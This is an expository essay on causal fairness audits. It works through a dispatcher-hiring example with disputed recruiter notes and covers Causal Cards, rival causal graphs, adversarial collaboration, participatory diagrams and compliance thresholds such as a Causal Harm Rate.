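The analyst fills in a Causal Card, a six-part document that goes with the audit to the people who will act on it. One part gives the claim's status, which is stable if the claim holds under the plausible alternatives, assumption-sensitive if it depends on a disputed assumption, and unresolved if the evidence cannot support a conclusion either way. The status applies only to that claim, because the same graph may support one claim well and leave another open.

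Zanna and colleagues set no numerical boundaries between these statuses, so two auditors could reasonably choose different labels for the same evidence. In their example, which uses the Adult income data, they label the finding "assumption-sensitive / unresolved".

The table shows a card for the dispatcher audit, before and after a rejected applicant challenges it.

| Part of the card | First version | After the challenge |
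|---|---|---|
| Setting and claim | Interviews for dispatcher jobs; recruiters treat equally available men and women alike | Same |
| Causal representation | Sex → availability → recruiter's note → interview | Adds an arrow from sex to recruiter's note |
| Assumptions and omissions | Notes are accurate; the hiring director considers night availability a permissible criterion; the auditor has not heard the calls | The applicant disputes the accuracy of the notes |
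| Stability and contestability | No gap between men and women with the same noted availability | Inaccurate notes could explain between 0 and 10 points of the gap |
| Status | Stable | Assumption-sensitive |
| Response | Continue hiring as before | Let applicants enter their own availability online; check the call recordings |

### Following one disputed arrow to a verdict

Recruiters marked 800 men and 400 women as available for night work. They interviewed 45% of the applicants they had marked as available and 20% of the others, and these rates were the same for men and women. The auditor therefore found no gap between the sexes after controlling for the recruiters' notes on availability.

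The rejected applicant says she told the recruiter she could work nights, but the recruiter asked about her children and marked her as unavailable. If recruiters did this to other women, controlling for the recruiters' notes hides discrimination. Harvard's critics made the same objection to controlling for the personal rating.

A wrong note lowers a woman's chance of an interview from 45% to 20%, so women lose 25 interviews for every 100 wrong notes. If women were as available as men, recruiters wrongly marked 400 of them, which would explain the whole gap of 100 interviews. If the notes were accurate, they explain none of the gap.

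The auditor listens to a random sample of calls with 100 women and 100 men whom recruiters marked as unavailable. Forty of the women and none of the men had said they could work nights. At that rate, about 240 of all 600 women marked as unavailable had wrong notes, which implies about 60 lost interviews, or 6 of the 10 points. Allowing for sampling error, the range is about 4.5 to 7.5 points.

The auditor withdraws the original claim and issues a new one, marked "stable", that women lost interviews because of recruiters' notes. The company offers interviews to the women it wrongly passed over and stops using recruiters' notes. If the recordings had matched the notes, the original claim would have become stable again, with better evidence than before.

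The remaining 4 points arise because more women than men said they could not work nights. Whether this counts against the company depends partly on how much night work the job requires. The hiring director judged this path permissible. A critic could dispute that judgment separately, but the recordings would not resolve that dispute.

Zanna and colleagues have not tested Causal Cards with auditors, managers or affected people. Nobody knows yet whether a card would make a company more likely to act on a challenge like this one.

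### Delay and empty disclosure

A company that benefits from its current practice has a reason to prolong any dispute about causes. Zanna and colleagues warn that institutions may play down uncertainty when they want to approve a system and emphasize it when they want to delay a remedy.

But a company can often act before anyone has settled the cause. Letting applicants enter their own availability would cost the delivery company little if the notes were accurate and would prevent up to 100 lost interviews if they were not, so it is sensible under either graph. Disciplining the recruiters should wait for the recordings, because it would be unjust if the notes were accurate. Zanna and colleagues similarly say that the response should depend on how severe and reversible the possible harm is, and that uncertainty about serious discrimination can justify extra precaution.

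Some interim remedies do harm if the challenger is wrong. If the company ignored availability, for example, it might be unable to staff its night shifts. In such cases, someone has to decide who bears the risk of a mistake, as courts do when they assign the burden of proof.

Critics can prolong disputes too, by suggesting one hidden factor after another. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, sets a standard that would exclude many of these suggestions. Anyone who proposes a different role for a variable must cite evidence for the mechanism or give a substantive reason for testing it as a hypothetical, beyond the possibility that "someone might disagree." Okubo also treats two graphs as interchangeable if they allow exactly the same sets of control variables, since they would lead to the same estimates. An auditor estimating a total effect therefore doesn't need to settle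 a dispute between two such graphs.

Disclosure can also become a formality if a company fills in every card with a sentence such as "unobserved factors may exist", which gives a critic nothing to investigate. A better entry would name the evidence that could overturn the claim, such as the call recordings. Zanna and colleagues accept that disclosure is not enough and that institutions also need a process for hearing challenges. A deadline for the auditor's reply, and a reviewer whom the company cannot overrule, would make the card harder to ignore.

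### Choosing rival graphs before seeing the results

Analysts might choose whichever graph makes their employer look fair. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) describes a related problem, "fairness hacking", in which a developer makes a discriminatory model look fair by changing how they evaluate it. It proposes calculating results for every combination of design and evaluation choices, so that readers can see whether a favorable score is typical.

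Okubo argues that pooling regressions with every combination of control variables can mislead, because some combinations are wrong under any plausible graph and others are right only under some graphs. In an example about whether union membership raises wages, researchers disagree about whether occupation is a confounder, because it affects who joins a union, or a mediator, because membership affects which jobs people get. When Okubo pooled all the regressions, one in five estimates was negative, and the overall result failed a standard robustness test. But the estimated effect was positive and statistically significant under each of the six candidate graphs for which suitable controls existed. Under a seventh graph, in which occupation was both a confounder and a mediator, no set of controls in the data could identify the effect.

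Okubo recommends drawing the rival graphs before estimating anything, and ideally registering them. The analyst should ask the person most likely to dispute the finding to draw the graph under which it fails, and should include the defensible graph least favorable to the analyst's position. At the delivery company, the rejected applicant could have added her arrow before the auditor calculated any gap. Okubo's applications concern wages, job training and hurricane deaths, so they do not test the method in a fairness audit.

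Adversarial collaboration goes further by having opponents run the study together. As *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* describes it, they identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the dispute, collect that evidence jointly, and publish the results regardless of which side the evidence supports. Opponents can also set a benchmark in advance. In *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*, one side preregistered 20% as a problematic level of student support for restrictions. The researchers admit that this figure is somewhat arbitrary, but preregistering it meant that nobody could change it to suit the results.

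In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, but conflicts were usually minor or absent, and 27 said they would do it again. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. No one said the results favored the other side. These impressions are probably too favorable, because nobody who had abandoned a project responded. None of the published projects on the researchers' contact list audited an employer, lender or court.

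The closest example to a fairness audit is a review of gender bias in US academic science. Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams had published analyses that found no hiring bias against women, while Shulamit Kahn had published analyses that found the opposite. Their joint review, *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science* (2023), covered research from 2000 to 2020 on tenure-track academics. It found that women had an advantage in hiring, were treated equally in grant funding, journal acceptances and recommendation letters, and faced bias in teaching ratings and salaries. It added that broader social factors may still hold women back in the areas where it found no bias.

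Ceci told PsyPost that the work took almost five years, which is far too long for an annual hiring audit. A company and a rejected applicant could still use parts of the procedure, such as agreeing in advance how many wrong notes would disprove the auditor's claim. But one scholar in the survey by Isch and colleagues felt anxious about working with a far more accomplished opponent, and a job applicant facing a company's statisticians would be at a much greater disadvantage. The applicant would need an independent expert and someone to pay for one.

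### Building graphs with the people affected

People who have been through a decision process may know about causes missing from its records. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) discusses an algorithm that selected US patients for extra medical care. Its developers used past spending to measure medical need, which assumes that sicker patients spend more whatever their background. Black patients had less access to care and therefore spent less, so the algorithm underestimated their needs.

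Martin and colleagues think Black patients could probably have exposed this mistake if they had helped plan the system. They propose that affected communities build causal diagrams with developers and learn to use the method themselves. Unlike the usual causal graphs, these diagrams can include feedback loops. For example, higher credit scores in a group lead to more loans, and payments or defaults on those loans then raise or lower the group's scores. Martin and colleagues do not test the method in a fairness audit.

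*Shared community perspectives on how gender shapes coronary heart disease healthcare* (Felmingham, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes one such process, carried out in two three-hour online workshops in Australia. Participants individually identified factors that had shaped care, then took turns presenting the ones they considered most important. The group connected these with arrows and revised the resulting diagram at the second workshop. One path ran from caring responsibilities and long travel distances to women missing the care they needed. An auditor with only attendance records might have concluded that these women had chosen not to attend.

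Experts can dominate a process like this. The nine participants included three patients, four practitioners, an advocate and a practitioner who was also an academic, although some had more than one role. The facilitators, who were also researchers on the study, tried to limit their own influence by using participants' wording, asking each person for suggestions and making changes only with the group's agreement. These safeguards are sensible, but requiring agreement could exclude an arrow that only a minority supports. An auditor should keep such an arrow in a rival graph.

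The completed diagram records what nine people believed, and the study did not test whether its arrows were correct. The study's recruitment may also have attracted people who were already concerned about gender bias. An auditor could use the diagram as a source of hypotheses to check against other evidence.

Other trials have tested parts of this approach. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 members of the public created their own fairness criteria for a credit-rating system. Such criteria could help decide which paths are permissible, but the participants were not auditing a real lender. *D-BIAS* (2022) describes software that lets users edit a causal graph and weaken or remove links they consider unfair. In a user study, it did better than an automated approach on trust, interpretability and accountability. Trust is weak evidence that a graph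 is right, since people may trust a graph because they helped make it.

### Compliance thresholds

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose a stricter system for institutions such as lenders. Before using a model, a lender publishes a causal graph and labels each path as allowed or forbidden. It then attaches a digital fingerprint of the graph to the record of every decision, so that it cannot secretly substitute another graph later. The main test is

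Causal Harm Rate = share of applicants whose decision would change if their protected attribute changed along the forbidden paths only

A rate above 0.05 counts as noncompliance. Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the system on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, using a graph that two experts helped draw. In one simulation, the lender discriminated directly against women and approved 45% of men and 16% of women. The researchers then recalculated the rate with two incorrect graphs.

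| Graph | Causal Harm Rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct graph | 0.430 | Noncompliant |
| Arrow from gender to decision left out | 0.012 | Compliant |
| Unnecessary arrow added | 0.445 | Noncompliant |

A lender could therefore pass by publishing a graph that omits the crucial arrow. The digital fingerprint would prove that the lender had used this graph consistently, but not that the graph was right.

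Another of their results is hard to reconcile with their equations. They simulated a lender that penalized applicants over 55 and reported a rate of 0.386 for gender. But gender does not influence age in their equations, so the penalty creates no path from gender to the decision. They also applied the method to the German Credit data, but they have not tested it at a working lender.

A fixed threshold makes enforcement simpler but allows some discrimination. At the delivery company, correcting the effect of sex on recruiters' notes would give 60 more women an interview, while about 75 men would lose theirs if recruiters treated them as they treated women. The rate is 135 out of 2,000, or about 0.07, so the company fails. If recruiters had wrongly marked 150 women instead of 240, the rate would be just under 0.05. The company would pass, even though recruiters had kept about 37 women from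 getting an interview.

Ferrara criticizes fixed thresholds for ignoring group size. Under the four-fifths rule, a common US guideline, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer that hires 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women fails, although the difference could easily be due to chance. If the same employer hired 4,000 of 10,000 men and 3,400 of 10,000 women, it would pass, although chance could hardly explain the gap. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and identify when a group is too small for a verdict.

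Thresholds are more useful for deciding when an institution must investigate or take an interim step than for declaring it fair. A regulator could also require lenders to calculate the Causal Harm Rate under a challenger's graph as well as their own. In the simulation, the two results would be 0.012 and 0.430, and the regulator would know which arrow to investigate.
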